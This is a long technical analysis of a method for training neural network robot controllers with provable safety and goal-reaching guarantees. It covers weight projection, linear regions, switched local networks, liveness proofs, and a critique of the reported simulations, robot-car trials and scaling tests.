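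Adding one fixed hidden unit per state variable prevents this problem. If the cell is a box and lᵢ is the lower limit of state variable xᵢ, the unit for xᵢ computes max(xᵢ − lᵢ, 0), which equals xᵢ − lᵢ throughout the cell. Later layers can copy this value because it is never negative. The output layer can then produce any law in P by giving every other unit zero weight, so the program always has a solution. In the worked example, this unit was max(x, 0).

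The program can also fail because its constraints are stricter than the safety proof needs. The proof requires only that the action at each state x equal Kx + b for some (K, b) in P, and the pair may differ from state to state. On q₂, P₁ allows any action between −0.5x − 0.2 and −0.4x. The constant action −1.2 stays within these limits throughout the cell and gives next states from 1.2 to 2.7, which is exactly Post(q₂, P₁). The single-unit network produces this action when w = 0 and c = −1.2, although (0, −1.2) is far outside P₁.

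When P is a box and no state variable changes sign in the cell, the limits on the action are affine in x. A linear program could then check them at the vertices and accept more safe networks than the projection does.

### The cost of listing linear regions

The list of regions has to be complete, because a missing region could have a law outside P. A single hidden layer of w units cuts an n-dimensional state space along at most w hyperplanes, which gives at most

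C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + ... + C(w, n)

regions, where C(w, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of w. In their simulations of a robot with three state variables, Sun and Shoukry use one hidden layer of four units per cell, so each local network has at most 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 regions. The six-unit networks in their 2022 simulations have at most 42.

In that paper, Sun and Shoukry note that a program can list the regions of a shallow network in polynomial time, but that this may not be possible for general networks. The formula above shows that the number of regions in a shallow network grows polynomially in w when the number of state variables is fixed. Stargalla and colleagues prove that if the number of state variables can also grow, counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions. A fast method for counting them would therefore give a fast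 way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network's function has more than one linear region is NP-hard.

Deep networks are harder to handle because the boundary of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it crosses a boundary from an earlier layer. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example in the plane where three first-layer units form seven regions. The bent boundary of one second-layer unit cuts six of them in two, for a total of 13.

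They also prove that, for almost all choices of weights, regions have at most 2n neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. A program that moves from each region to its neighbours therefore has few borders to cross per region. The difficulty is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Recent software can nevertheless list millions of regions. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, present a tool that lists the regions of deep ReLU networks in order to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium. It finds the first-layer regions inside a bounded domain, then treats each one as the domain for the second layer, and so on. Different processor cores can work on different regions without exchanging information. If the domain is the cell q, this procedure finds exactly the regions that the projection needs, together with their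 vertices. Their timings on a 64-core processor include:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander controller | 8 | 2 of 64 units | 734 | 4.6 |
| Model of a rabbit's shape | 3 | 3 of 16 units | 31,168 | 5.2 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 6 of 50 units | 39,835 | 8.0 |
| Rejoin control benchmark | 8 | 2 of 256 units | 6,370,164 | 940.2 |

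The two competing tools failed to finish the largest network within an hour. The number of hidden units is a poor predictor of the number of regions. The rabbit network has 48 hidden units and the lunar lander controller has 128, yet the rabbit network has over 40 times as many regions in its domain.

A long list of regions also makes the projection's linear program large. With eight inputs, one output and a box-shaped partition, each region adds 18 inequalities. A network with as many regions as the largest one in the table would need about 115 million, in addition to the constraints at the vertices. The hidden weights also change in every round of training, so each projection needs a new list. Sun and Shoukry avoid most of this computation by using tiny local networks. The combined controller can still have many regions, because each cell contributes its own.

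### Joining the local networks

To combine the local networks into one controller, Sun and Shoukry attach a switch to each of them. A cell is the set of states that satisfy some list of linear inequalities Gx ≤ g. For each inequality, a unit with fixed weights computes

Step(g − Gx),

where Step(z) is 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The product of these values is 1 inside the cell and 0 outside. The controller multiplies each local network's output by this product and adds up the results from all the cells. A box in n dimensions needs 2n step units, or six for a robot with three state variables.

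Theorem 10 extends the safety guarantee to the whole controller. If each local network has been projected onto a safe partition for its cell, no trajectory that starts in a safe cell ever enters an obstacle. This follows from Theorem 5, because the active local network applies a law from a safe partition at each step. Theorem 10 also gives a separate condition for reaching the goal.

Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, the combined controller has step units that let the action jump at a boundary between cells, as it must with P₂ in q₁ and P₁ in q₂. Replacing each step with a steep ramp would make the controller continuous, but it would mix the two outputs near the boundary. The mixed action may fit neither partition, so the proof would not cover it.

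The published switches also have a fault where two cells share a face. Since Step(0) = 1, each cell includes its boundary, so both switches are on there and the controller adds two complete actions. Suppose the local networks for q₁ and q₂ both apply u = −0.5x − 0.2, which belongs to P₁. At x = 2 each outputs −1.2, and either action alone would move the state to 1.2. Their sum is −2.4, which moves it to 2 + 0.4 − 2.4 = 0.

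In the running example, 0 is in the goal, so no harm results. But suppose the states from 0 to 0.3 were an obstacle and the goal were [0.3, 1]. The safe partitions for q₁ and q₂ would stay the same, because P₁ leads from q₁ to [0.4, 1.6] and from q₂ to [1.2, 2.7]. Both local networks would still satisfy the conditions of Theorem 10, but the combined controller would drive the system from x = 2 into the obstacle. In a three-dimensional grid, eight cells can meet at an interior corner, and their actions can all add up.

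Few states lie exactly on a boundary, but a controller can steer the system onto one, as the two-unit controller in the first example did from every state in [2, 3).

Half-open cells remove the fault. If the cells are [1, 2) and [2, 3), the state 2 belongs only to the second, and a switch that outputs 0 at its cell's upper limit implements this. The safety proof still holds because each half-open cell lies inside the closed cell for which the posterior was computed. Sun and Shoukry (2022) replace the sum with an activation map, a function that selects one local network for each state, so two outputs are never added.

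## Why reaching the goal is harder to guarantee than avoiding obstacles

A controller can be provably safe and still never reach the goal. In the running example, suppose the local network for q₁ = [1, 2] uses laws from P₂, which raise the state, and the one for q₂ = [2, 3] uses laws from P₁, which lower it. Both choices are safe, so the system never enters the obstacle above 3. But from q₁ the next state is at least 1.05, and from q₂ it is at least 1.2, so the system moves back and forth between the two cells forever and never enters the goal [0, 1].

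For each cell, the designer therefore has to pick a safe partition that brings the system closer to the goal, and then show that the trained networks drive the system to the goal.

### The predecessor graph

An edge towards the goal in the posterior graph does not show that the system will get there, since only some of the states in the cell may make the move. Sun and Shoukry therefore work out which states can make the transition. The predecessor of a cell q′ under a partition P is

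Pre(q′, P) = { x : f(x, Kx + b) lies in q′ for some (K, b) in P }.

The predecessor graph has an edge from a safe cell q to q′ if q intersects Pre(q′, P) for at least one P in P_safe(q), and the edge's label lists all such partitions. One state in q and one law in P are enough to create an edge. If the posteriors were exact, the posterior graph would have the same edges under the safe partitions. The predecessor graph also provides the set q ∩ Pre(q′, P), which contains the states in q that can move to q′.

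Under P₁, the next state from x lies between 0.5x + 0.1x² − 0.2 and 0.6x + 0.1x². Setting each expression equal to 1 divides q₁ into three parts:

- From 1 to about 1.359, every law in P₁ leads to the goal in one step.
- From there to about 1.772, some laws lead to the goal and others leave the state above 1.
- Above 1.772, even the strongest law, u = −0.5x − 0.2, leaves the state above 1.

The set q₁ ∩ Pre(goal, P₁) is therefore [1, 1.772]. It includes the middle part, where the outcome depends on which control law training produces.

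### Ranking the partitions

Let Dist(q) be the number of edges on the shortest path from q to the goal in the predecessor graph. In the example, Dist(q₁) = 1 and Dist(q₂) = 2. For each safe partition P, Sun and Shoukry find the set C(q, P) of successor cells of q that are closer to the goal and lie on a path that meets the deadline of T steps. They measure the volume of states in q from which some law in P leads into C(q, P), and assign q the partition for which this volume is largest.

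| Cell | Safe partition | Closer cells | States that can progress | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | P₁ | goal | 1 to 1.772 | 0.772 |
| q₁ | P₂ | none | none | 0 |
| q₂ | P₁ | q₁ | 2 to 2.815 | 0.815 |

The ranking picks P₁ in both cells, which prevents the endless back-and-forth described above.

The volume is a crude measure because a state counts if even one law makes progress from it. Let P₃ be a smaller box inside P₁, with k between −0.5 and −0.45 and b between −0.2 and −0.1. Both boxes contain the strongest law, so both score 0.772 in q₁. Yet every law in P₃ reaches the goal from states up to about 1.558, compared with 1.359 for P₁. Sun and Shoukry present the ranking as a heuristic and note that the designer may have to try the remaining partitions in turn.

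### The condition on the trained networks

Let Reach(q, N) be the set of states that the system can reach in one step from q under the trained local network N. Theorem 10 guarantees liveness if, for every safe cell q with its assigned partition P,

Reach(q, N) lies inside the union of the cells in C(q, P).

Every step then takes the system to a cell with a smaller distance, until it reaches the goal at distance 0. A single edge can't shorten the distance by more than 1, because Dist is the length of a shortest path. The condition therefore requires the system to reach the goal in exactly Dist(q) steps from every state in q. This is strict because the shortest path may exist only thanks to a few favourable states in each cell.

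Weight projection does not enforce this condition, so the designer has to check it after training. The control law is known on each linear region of a local network, so a reachability tool can over-approximate the next states and test whether they all lie in cells closer to the goal. If the test fails for one cell, Sun and Shoukry suggest further training only that cell's network, using extra data from the cell. The other networks need no new check because their conditions depend on distances that come from all the safe partitions. These distances stay the same even if the designer assigns the failing cell a different partition.

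According to the paper's conclusion, the method removes the need for "post-training formal verification". This is true for safety, but for liveness, according to the overview, the method "needs an extra step of formally verifying the resulting neural networks" and success depends on training effort and data quality.

### A condition that no network can meet

In the running example, the check fails for every network, so more training cannot help. The only cell closer to the goal than q₁ is the goal itself, so the network would have to send every state in q₁ there in one step, and no law in P₁ does this from states above 1.772. Likewise, states in q₂ above 2.815 cannot reach q₁ in one step. The only other safe partition, P₂ in q₁, makes no progress.

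Even so, every controller that uses only laws from P₁ reaches the goal from anywhere in the two cells within six steps. The slowest case starts at 3 and uses the law u = −0.4x, which gives the states 2.7, 2.349, 1.961, 1.561, 1.181 and finally 0.848. The next state increases with x, k and b, so no other start or choice of laws takes longer.

A finer grid does not remove the problem, because some cell will still contain 1.772 in its interior. That cell has distance 1 because part of it can reach the goal, but the rest of it must miss. Placing a cell boundary at exactly that point would help only if the cells are half-open, since a closed cell above the boundary would still contain the point and have distance 1. The exact value is 5√0.73 − 2.5, which is irrational, so a grid whose boundaries are finite decimals cannot have a boundary there. With two or more state variables, the edge of the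 predecessor set is usually curved, and a grid of boxes cannot match it exactly.

Even if a boundary did fall on the right point, the network would have to apply exactly the strongest law to states just below it, because any weaker law would miss the goal from there. Stronger controls only move the failure elsewhere. If the strongest law were u = −0.8x, all of q₁ could reach the goal in one step, but so could the states of q₂ up to about 2.317, which would give q₂ distance 1 and make it fail instead.

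### Working backwards from the goal

Symbolic control has a standard calculation that avoids these optimistic distances. It starts from the goal and adds a cell only when some partition is certain to lead into the set found so far. With Next taken from the posterior graph,

W₀ = { goal },
Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ ∪ { q : for some P, every cell in Next(q, P) is in Wⱼ₋₁ }.

In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) also require q to have at least one successor when they define the underlying operator. Without this requirement, an obstacle would join the set, because it has no outgoing edges and so no successor outside Wⱼ₋₁. For reach-avoid problems, the version in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) enlarges the target set step by step while staying within the safety constraint.

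Labeling the cells requires similar care if the goal is not itself a cell. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) labels a cell as part of the goal only if the cell lies entirely inside the goal, but labels it as an obstacle if it touches one at all.

If q joins at stage j, every law in the corresponding partition leads into Wⱼ₋₁, so the system reaches the goal within j steps. This holds for any network that the projection places in that partition, so there is no need to check liveness after training. The calculation is also fast because a program can handle each transition only once. For each cell and partition, the program keeps a count of the successors that have not yet joined. When a cell joins, the program lowers the counts of its predecessors, and a cell joins when one of its counts reaches zero.

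With the two original cells and P₁, nothing joins, because q₁ has an edge to itself. The calculation succeeds with the smaller family P₃ and cells of width 0.5. Sun and Shoukry do not carry out this calculation, but the example is small enough to do by hand. The next state from x now lies between 0.5x + 0.1x² − 0.2 and 0.55x + 0.1x² − 0.1:

| Cell | Next state | Joins at stage | Dist | Can a network meet Theorem 10's condition? |
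|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.95 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.775 to 1.4 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.675 to 2.45 | 4 | 2 | no |

Every controller in P₃ therefore reaches the goal within four steps from anywhere in [1, 3]. The bound is tight because the slowest law needs all four steps from 3, moving the state to 2.45, 1.848, 1.258 and then 0.750. Theorem 10's condition still fails in two of the four cells.

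The proof of Theorem 10 works with any whole number that falls at every step until the goal is reached, not only the shortest distance, so the designer could replace Dist with the stage at which each cell joins. Such a number is the well-founded quantity that Alpern and Schneider describe for liveness proofs.

### What the certainty costs

The proof for P₃ does not cover most of the controllers in P₁. P₃'s box has a quarter of the area of P₁'s, and at x = 3 it allows actions between −1.7 and −1.45, half the range that P₁ allows. It excludes u = −0.4x, which is safe and reaches the goal in at most six steps. If the expert brakes more gently than P₃ permits, the network has to deviate from the expert for the proof to apply.

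The designer could instead keep all of P₁ and use cells of width 0.25. The eight cells then join one at a time, starting from the goal, which proves arrival within eight steps. Refining the grid helps here, unlike with Theorem 10's condition, but it doubles the number of cells. The time bound is also loose. Every controller in P₁ arrives within six steps, but this proof does not establish that.

The proof of arrival also tolerates less model error than the proof of safety. With P₃ and cells of width 0.5, suppose a disturbance can shift each next state by up to d. The cell [1, 1.5] can then lead to states as high as 0.95 + d, so it no longer joins at the first stage once d exceeds 0.05. The safety proof holds for d up to 0.4. The real system would still reach the goal when d = 0.4, because the state falls by at least 0.05 at every step, so most of the lost tolerance comes from the coarse cells.

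Ait Si and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a general method. For each cell, they compute a margin, which is how far the cell's successors can spread without leaving the sets used in the backward calculation. The controller still meets its specification under any disturbance within these margins. They prove that the margins are larger than an earlier bound, which had to preserve the whole relation between the graph and the system regardless of the specification.

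### Loops that block the proof

Self-loops, the edges from a cell to itself, explain much of the difference between proving safety and proving that the controller reaches the goal. The safety calculation marks unsafe cells. This is equivalent to keeping a cell when some partition leads only to cells kept so far. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) uses the same equivalence to compute one operator from the other.

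The safety and liveness calculations both test whether all of a cell's successors lie in a given set. The safety calculation starts with every cell outside the obstacles and removes those that fail the test, while the liveness calculation starts with the goal and adds those that pass. A cell outside both the obstacles and the goal whose only successor is itself therefore stays in the safety set but never joins the liveness set, because it would already have to be in that set to pass.

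*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the graph has no memory. It does not distinguish states that are about to leave a cell from states that will remain for another step, so a path on the graph can follow the self-loop forever. Some self-loops, such as the one at 2 under the two-unit controller, reflect how the system actually behaves, so no sound method can remove them.

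If the system always leaves the cell eventually, Peper and colleagues remove the loop after proving the escape. Starting with the whole cell R₀ = q, they compute a box around the next states from Rⱼ and intersect it with Rⱼ to get Rⱼ₊₁. If Rⱼ is empty for some j, no trajectory can stay in the cell for j steps. They apply this to a fixed controller, but it also works for a whole partition if the box covers every law in it. For P₁ and the two original cells, the sets are:

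- q₁: [1, 2], [1, 1.6], [1, 1.216], then empty.
- q₂: [2, 3], [2, 2.7], [2, 2.349], then empty.

The system therefore leaves each cell within three steps. Under P₁, it can leave q₂ only for q₁, and q₁ only for the goal, so it reaches the goal within six steps. That bound is the exact worst case for P₁, and the proof requires neither smaller cells nor a smaller family. The deadline must still allow for the removed loops, because each remaining edge can take up to three steps.

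Removing self-loops does not remove longer cycles, in which the graph allows the system to keep circling through several cells that the real system must eventually leave. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) adds this missing information to the graph as "persistent live groups", which record that the system must eventually make progress if the controller keeps choosing certain actions. In a robot motion example, this makes it possible to compute a correct strategy from the abstract graph.

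Peper and colleagues measured how much removing self-loops helps. They used two systems with fixed controllers, a car that must build up speed to climb a hill and a unicycle robot that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. For each, they used dense simulation to estimate which cells satisfy the specification, then counted how many of these they could verify using the graph. They built the successor sets from boxes, tighter polytopes or random samples, though random samples give only a statistical guarantee.

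| Successor sets | Hill car, before | Hill car, after | Unicycle, before | Unicycle, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 83.6% | 89.5% | 19.2% | 19.6% |
| Polytopes | 89.1% | 89.8% | 19.5% | 40.1% |
| Samples | 90.0% | 93.3% | 24.0% | 63.0% |

With boxes as successor sets, removing nearly all of the unicycle's self-loops barely changed its result. Other paths in the graph that no real trajectory follows must still have been blocking the proofs. Tighter successor sets eliminate some of these paths, and removing self-loops made a large difference only with these tighter sets.

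For the hill car with boxes, splitting cells wherever a false path blocked a proof raised the proportion proved from 8.1% on a 20-by-20 grid to 43.0% with about 6,500 cells, and took 77 minutes. With a uniform grid of 10,000 cells, which took less than a second to build, the proportion was 83.6% before any loops were removed. For the unicycle with boxes, splitting lowered the proportion from 9.4% to 4.5%.

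## What the simulations, the robot car and the scaling tests showed

Sun and Shoukry tested their 2021 method on a simulated robot and on a small robot car. They also timed it on finer grids and in up to ten dimensions.

### The simulated robot

The simulated robot has three state variables: its coordinates x and y and its heading θ. The controller has one output, the turning rate u. With a constant speed v and steps of 0.1 seconds, the model is

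x⁺ = x + 0.1v cos θ,
y⁺ = y + 0.1v sin θ,
θ⁺ = θ + 0.1u.

Sun and Shoukry divided the allowed range of the four feedback parameters into 160 controller partitions, which works out at fewer than four intervals per parameter.

The two workspaces had different obstacles and goals. The first had a uniform grid of 552 cells, and the second had a non-uniform grid of 904. Both grids split the heading into eight 45-degree intervals, so they divided the position into only 69 and 113 cells, respectively.

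About 70% of the cells were safe. Some of the others are unsafe whatever the controller does. The turning rate u does not appear in the first two equations, so turning changes the robot's position only from the second step on. If a cell borders an obstacle and includes headings towards it, some states in the cell lead to a collision at the next step under every partition.

For each safe cell, Sun and Shoukry trained a network with one hidden layer of four units. The expert was a model predictive controller (MPC), which uses the model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. All the computation ran on a single processor core:

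| | Workspace 1 | Workspace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 552 | 904 |
| Safe cells | 400 | 632 |
| Computing reachable sets | 52.6 s | 88.1 s |
| Building the posterior graph | 82.3 s | 159.1 s |
| Finding the safe partitions | 0.06 s | 0.1 s |
| Assigning one to each cell | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |
| Collecting expert data | 367 s | 601 s |
| Training, with one projection at the end | 463 s | 695 s |

The total times are about 16 and 26 minutes. The finite model takes roughly 15% of that, and running the expert and training the networks take most of the rest, at a little over one second per network.

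Sun and Shoukry then plotted trajectories from starting states close to the obstacles or facing them. All of the trajectories reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

The collision-free runs add little to the proof, because Theorem 10 already guarantees safety from every safe cell. A collision would have pointed to a programming error or a gap in the theorem, but a few runs are unlikely to reveal either. For example, the fault in the published switches appears only if the robot lands exactly on a face shared by two cells.

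The arrivals matter more, because Theorem 10 guarantees them only if every state in a cell moves to a closer cell in one step. Every state in a cell at distance 1 must therefore already face the goal and be within 0.1v of it, the distance the robot covers in one 0.1-second step at speed v. The 2021 paper does not give v, but Sun and Shoukry used 0.3 metres per second for the same robot model in 2022. At that speed, the cell could be no more than 3 centimetres deep.

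The paper does not report whether the trained networks met this condition, so the evidence for liveness is the plotted trajectories. A larger random sample would have been more informative. For instance, if 300 random starts had all reached the goal, the failure rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence.

### The comparison with imitation learning

Sun and Shoukry also trained three networks on the same expert data without any safety constraint. They varied the architecture to improve performance and trained until the error on the data was low. For each network, they found starting states that led to a collision. The controllers trained with their method avoided the obstacles from the same states.

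| Controller | Hidden layers | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, small | 2 of 10 units | 161 |
| Imitation, medium | 2 of 64 units | 4,481 |
| Imitation, large | 3 of 128 units | 33,665 |
| One local network | 1 of 4 units | 21 |
| All local networks, workspace 1 | 400 networks | 8,400 |
| All local networks, workspace 2 | 632 networks | 13,272 |

Each imitation network is much larger than a single local network, but only the largest has more parameters than the combined controllers. The largest network failed too, so size alone doesn't explain the collisions.

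The comparison shows that a low training error did not make these three networks safe, since one collision is enough to prove a network unsafe. It does not show how often they fail, because the starting states were chosen where the imitation networks failed. A deliberate search can find such a start even if failures are as rare as the one start in 320 in the spike example. Comparing failure rates would require running both kinds of controller from the same random sample of starts.

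The imitation networks also had less information, because they learned only from the expert's actions, whereas the other method used the robot's equations and the exact positions of the obstacles. Sun and Shoukry don't report a closer comparison, in which the same 400 or 632 local networks are trained without the projection to separate its effect from that of training a network for each cell. They also don't compare their method with a shield or with verification after training, either of which could use the same model.

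The experiments also do not measure how much enforcing safety reduces performance. They do not compare travel times or the distance between the controller's actions and the expert's. There are also no figures for how much the projection changed the weights or how often its linear program had no solution, which is a real risk with only four hidden units per network.

### The robot car

The physical tests used PiCar, a small robotic vehicle that runs its neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A Vicon motion capture system measured the car's state in real time. Sun and Shoukry modelled the car as a bicycle with a driven rear wheel and a steered front wheel. To allow for errors in this model, they added a bounded disturbance when computing the reachable sets.

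The local networks were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of by imitating an expert. The car then drove several laps of a race track without leaving the safe region.

The robot car's laps show that the method can produce a controller that works on real hardware and that the training step can use reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence that the proof applies to the car, because that depends on the model's error staying within the assumed disturbance. Motion capture records the states needed to check this, but the paper reports neither the size of the disturbance nor the prediction errors during the laps. If the errors sometimes exceeded the bound, the car could still have completed the laps safely because it had room to spare.

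The paper also omits the number of laps, the car's speed and how close it came to the obstacles. The trial tested only safety, because a car that keeps circling a track has no final goal to reach.

Motion capture also hides a problem that a car relying on its own sensors would face. If a position error of a few centimetres makes the controller identify the wrong cell, it uses the neighbouring cell's network, whose laws may be unsafe in the car's actual cell. Widening the posteriors to allow for model error does not prevent this, because the widened sets are still calculated on the assumption that the controller has selected the right network.

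### Finer grids

To test how the computation grows, Sun and Shoukry doubled the number of cells in each workspace and raised the number of controller partitions from 160 to 320 and then 640. These are the times for the smallest and largest numbers of partitions:

| Workspace | Cells | Partitions | Safe cells | Reachable sets | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552 | 160 | 400 | 52.6 s | 82.3 s |
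| 1 | 552 | 640 | 400 | 223.1 s | 329.6 s |
| 1 | 1,104 | 160 | 800 | 108.2 s | 333.0 s |
| 1 | 1,104 | 640 | 800 | 451.5 s | 1,297.4 s |
| 2 | 904 | 160 | 632 | 88.1 s | 159.1 s |
| 2 | 904 | 640 | 632 | 393.2 s | 660.8 s |
| 2 | 1,808 | 160 | 1,264 | 202.1 s | 634.6 s |
| 2 | 1,808 | 640 | 1,264 | 778.2 s | 2,564.4 s |

When the number of cells doubles, the time to compute the reachable sets about doubles, but the time to build the graph quadruples, from 82.3 to 333.0 seconds in the first workspace and from 159.1 to 634.6 in the second. The time to build the graph therefore grows with the square of the number of cells, although the paper describes the growth as linear. The paper also describes the growth as linear in the number of partitions, which is right, since four times as many take about four times as long.

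One would expect this if the program compares every posterior with every cell. The smallest grid would then need about 49 million comparisons (552 × 552 × 160), and the doubled grid about 195 million. Both running times come to 1.7 microseconds per comparison.

The program could avoid the extra work by checking only the cells that each posterior overlaps. Each posterior is a box, so on a uniform grid, dividing the coordinates of its corners by the cell widths gives the range of those cells. Without such a change, the time to build the graph rises quickly as the grid gets finer. Doubling the number of cells in three dimensions is equivalent to halving their width along one axis. Halving it along all three would multiply the number of cells by 8 and the time to build the graph by 64, from 82 seconds to almost an hour and a half.

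The finer grids also did not enlarge the safe region. Splitting a safe cell gives two safe cells, because each half can reach only states that the whole cell could reach. The number of safe cells therefore had to at least double, and it exactly doubled in both workspaces. Using more controller partitions added no safe cells either. Smaller partitions might still help the networks reach the goal or follow the expert more closely, but the paper gives no performance results for the finer grids.

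### Up to ten dimensions

For the last test, Sun and Shoukry built graphs for a linear system with two inputs and between two and ten state variables:

| State variables | Cells | Reachable sets | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
| 6 | 1,104 | 11.7 s | 34.2 s |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57.1 s | 521.0 s |
| 10 | 17,664 | 258.1 s | 9,840.4 s |

They acknowledge that the number of cells and the computing time grow exponentially with the dimension, but conclude that the method can handle a high-dimensional system "in a reasonable amount of time". The ten-dimensional graph took 2 hours and 44 minutes to compute.

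The grid is very coarse. A system with n variables has 69 × 2ⁿ⁻² cells, so each added variable only doubles the count. This matches the 69 position cells of the first workspace with every further axis cut in two. If one of those axes were a car's speed, the grid would have only two speed ranges, slow and fast. The 2022 version of the test is only slightly finer in ten dimensions, with 59,049 cells, or three intervals per axis.

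The system is also unusually simple. The paper calls it a chain of integrators, a system in which each variable drives the next, as acceleration changes speed and speed changes position. But the equation it gives is

x⁺ = x + Bu,

in which no state variable affects any other. The two inputs can move the state only along the two directions given by the columns of B. In ten dimensions, the system therefore stays in a plane through its starting point, and the controller cannot reach a goal outside that plane.

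The number of controller partitions stayed fixed as well, although the number of feedback parameters rose from 6 to 22. Splitting the range of each of the 22 parameters in half would give more than four million partitions. The reported times cover only computing the reachable sets and building the graph, so the test does not show whether the ten-dimensional graph had any safe cells or whether a network could learn to control the system.

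A more realistic case is a car with six state variables: two coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Ten cells per axis give a million cells. If each reachable set takes as long as it did for the three-variable robot, the timings from the two workspaces imply roughly the following for a single core:

- With 160 partitions, the reachable sets would take 27 hours.
- Building the graph by comparing every posterior with every cell would take between six and nine years.
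- If 70% of the cells were safe, training their networks would take about nine days.

If direct lookup replaced the pairwise comparisons, computing the reachable sets would take most of the time. But 160 partitions are very few for this car, which has 14 feedback parameters when steering and acceleration are the inputs. Splitting each parameter's range in half gives 16,384 partitions, and their reachable sets would take nearly four months to compute. Sun and Shoukry point out that separate processors can compute them in parallel, so a hundred cores could finish in a little over a day. With ten state variables and ten cells per axis, the grid would have ten billion cells, 10,000 times as many as for this car.

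This difficulty affects the whole field. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) reports a consensus that an accurate abstraction often needs too many cells to compute, especially in high dimensions.

The structure of some systems makes much larger grids manageable. *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2025) reports tests with up to nine state variables and 10²⁷ cells, or 1,000 cells on each of nine axes. Each variable in these tests has its own input and random noise, and no variable affects another. The requirement that every variable stay between −5 and 5 therefore splits into nine one-dimensional problems, and time and memory grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. The wheeled robot's problem doesn't split this way, because the robot's heading affects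 both coordinates.

Another option for high-dimensional systems is to first build a model with fewer variables and divide only that model's state space into cells, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes. A safety proof for the original system then also needs a bound on how far its behavior can differ from the smaller model's.

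## Networks trained before the task is known, and networks that guide the search

The 2021 method requires the obstacle positions before training starts. If an obstacle moves, the designer has to find the safe partitions again and train new networks wherever the assigned partition changes. In their 2022 paper, Sun and Shoukry instead train the networks first, and a planner chooses among them once the obstacles, the goal and the instructions are known.

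### A library of networks

The networks can be trained before the task is known because weight projection keeps each network inside its partition regardless of where the obstacles are. The library can therefore hold one network for each pair of a cell and a partition, and the planner can treat each network as a move with known limits. Training needs only a nominal model of the robot and a cost function to minimise, such as energy use.

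A full library would need 132,480 networks for the 552 cells of the first workspace in the 2021 experiments and the 240 partitions of the 2022 simulations. Sun and Shoukry therefore train only the networks needed for a few example tasks. If a new task needs a missing network, the program copies the weights of the nearest trained one, judged by the distances between the centres of the cells and of the partitions. It then trains the copy briefly and projects it onto the missing network's partition.

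Once the task is known, the planner builds a Markov decision process (MDP), a finite graph in which each action leads to the next states with given probabilities. Each action is a controller partition P. The probability of moving from cell q to cell q′ under P is the probability that the real system lands in q′ when it starts at the centre z of q and applies the control input κ(z), where κ is the control law at the centre of P. This probability is easy to compute because the model error follows a normal distribution.

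Suppose the running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1x² + u, also has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The centre of q₂ = [2, 3] is 2.5 and the central law of P₁ is −0.45x − 0.1, so the expected next state is 1.9. The MDP therefore moves from q₂ to q₁ with probability 84% and stays in q₂ with probability 16%. From the centre of q₁ = [1, 2], the expected next state is 0.95, which gives a 69% chance of entering the goal [0, 1]. The posterior graph, in contrast, accounts for every state in the cell and every law in the partition.

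### Tasks that need memory

The user states the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Sun and Shoukry allow two kinds of formula, bounded LTL and syntactically co-safe LTL, and a finite run can satisfy either kind. Bounded LTL puts time limits on the operators. In syntactically co-safe LTL, every successful run has a finite beginning that guarantees success.

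For some tasks, the right action depends on what has already happened. Suppose the system starts in q₁ and must visit q₂ before it goes to the goal. If it uses P₁ in q₁, the state falls and never enters q₂. If it uses P₂ in q₁ and P₁ in q₂, it moves back and forth between the two cells forever, as before. No fixed choice for q₁ completes the task, so the system has to use P₂ there before it visits q₂ and P₁ afterwards.

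An ordinary state-feedback network receives only the system state x, so it cannot distinguish the first passage through q₁ from the second. A finite automaton can store the missing information. In this task its states are "q₂ not yet visited", "q₂ visited", "done" and "failed", and it updates its state whenever the system enters a new cell. Standard software translates the formula into such an automaton.

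Deadlines also require memory, because a risky move towards the goal may be the best choice with one step left, even if a slower, safer route would be better with ten. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, describe a reach-avoid task with a limit of K steps as a special case in which the automaton's states count the steps.

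### Choosing the networks

The planner combines the MDP and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs (q, s) of a cell and an automaton state. It then works backwards from the deadline H. Let V_k(q, s) be the highest probability of completing the task from (q, s) when k steps have passed. If s is a "done" state, V_k is 1. At the deadline, V_H is 0 for every other s. Before the deadline,

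V_k(q, s) = max over P of Σ p(q′ | q, P) V_{k+1}(q′, s′),

where the sum runs over the cells q′, p is the MDP's transition probability and s′ is the automaton state after the system enters q′. The partition that gives the maximum determines which network the robot uses. The choice depends on the cell, the automaton state and the step number.

If the task is to reach the goal from q₂ in two steps, the example gives 0.84 × 0.69, or about 58%.

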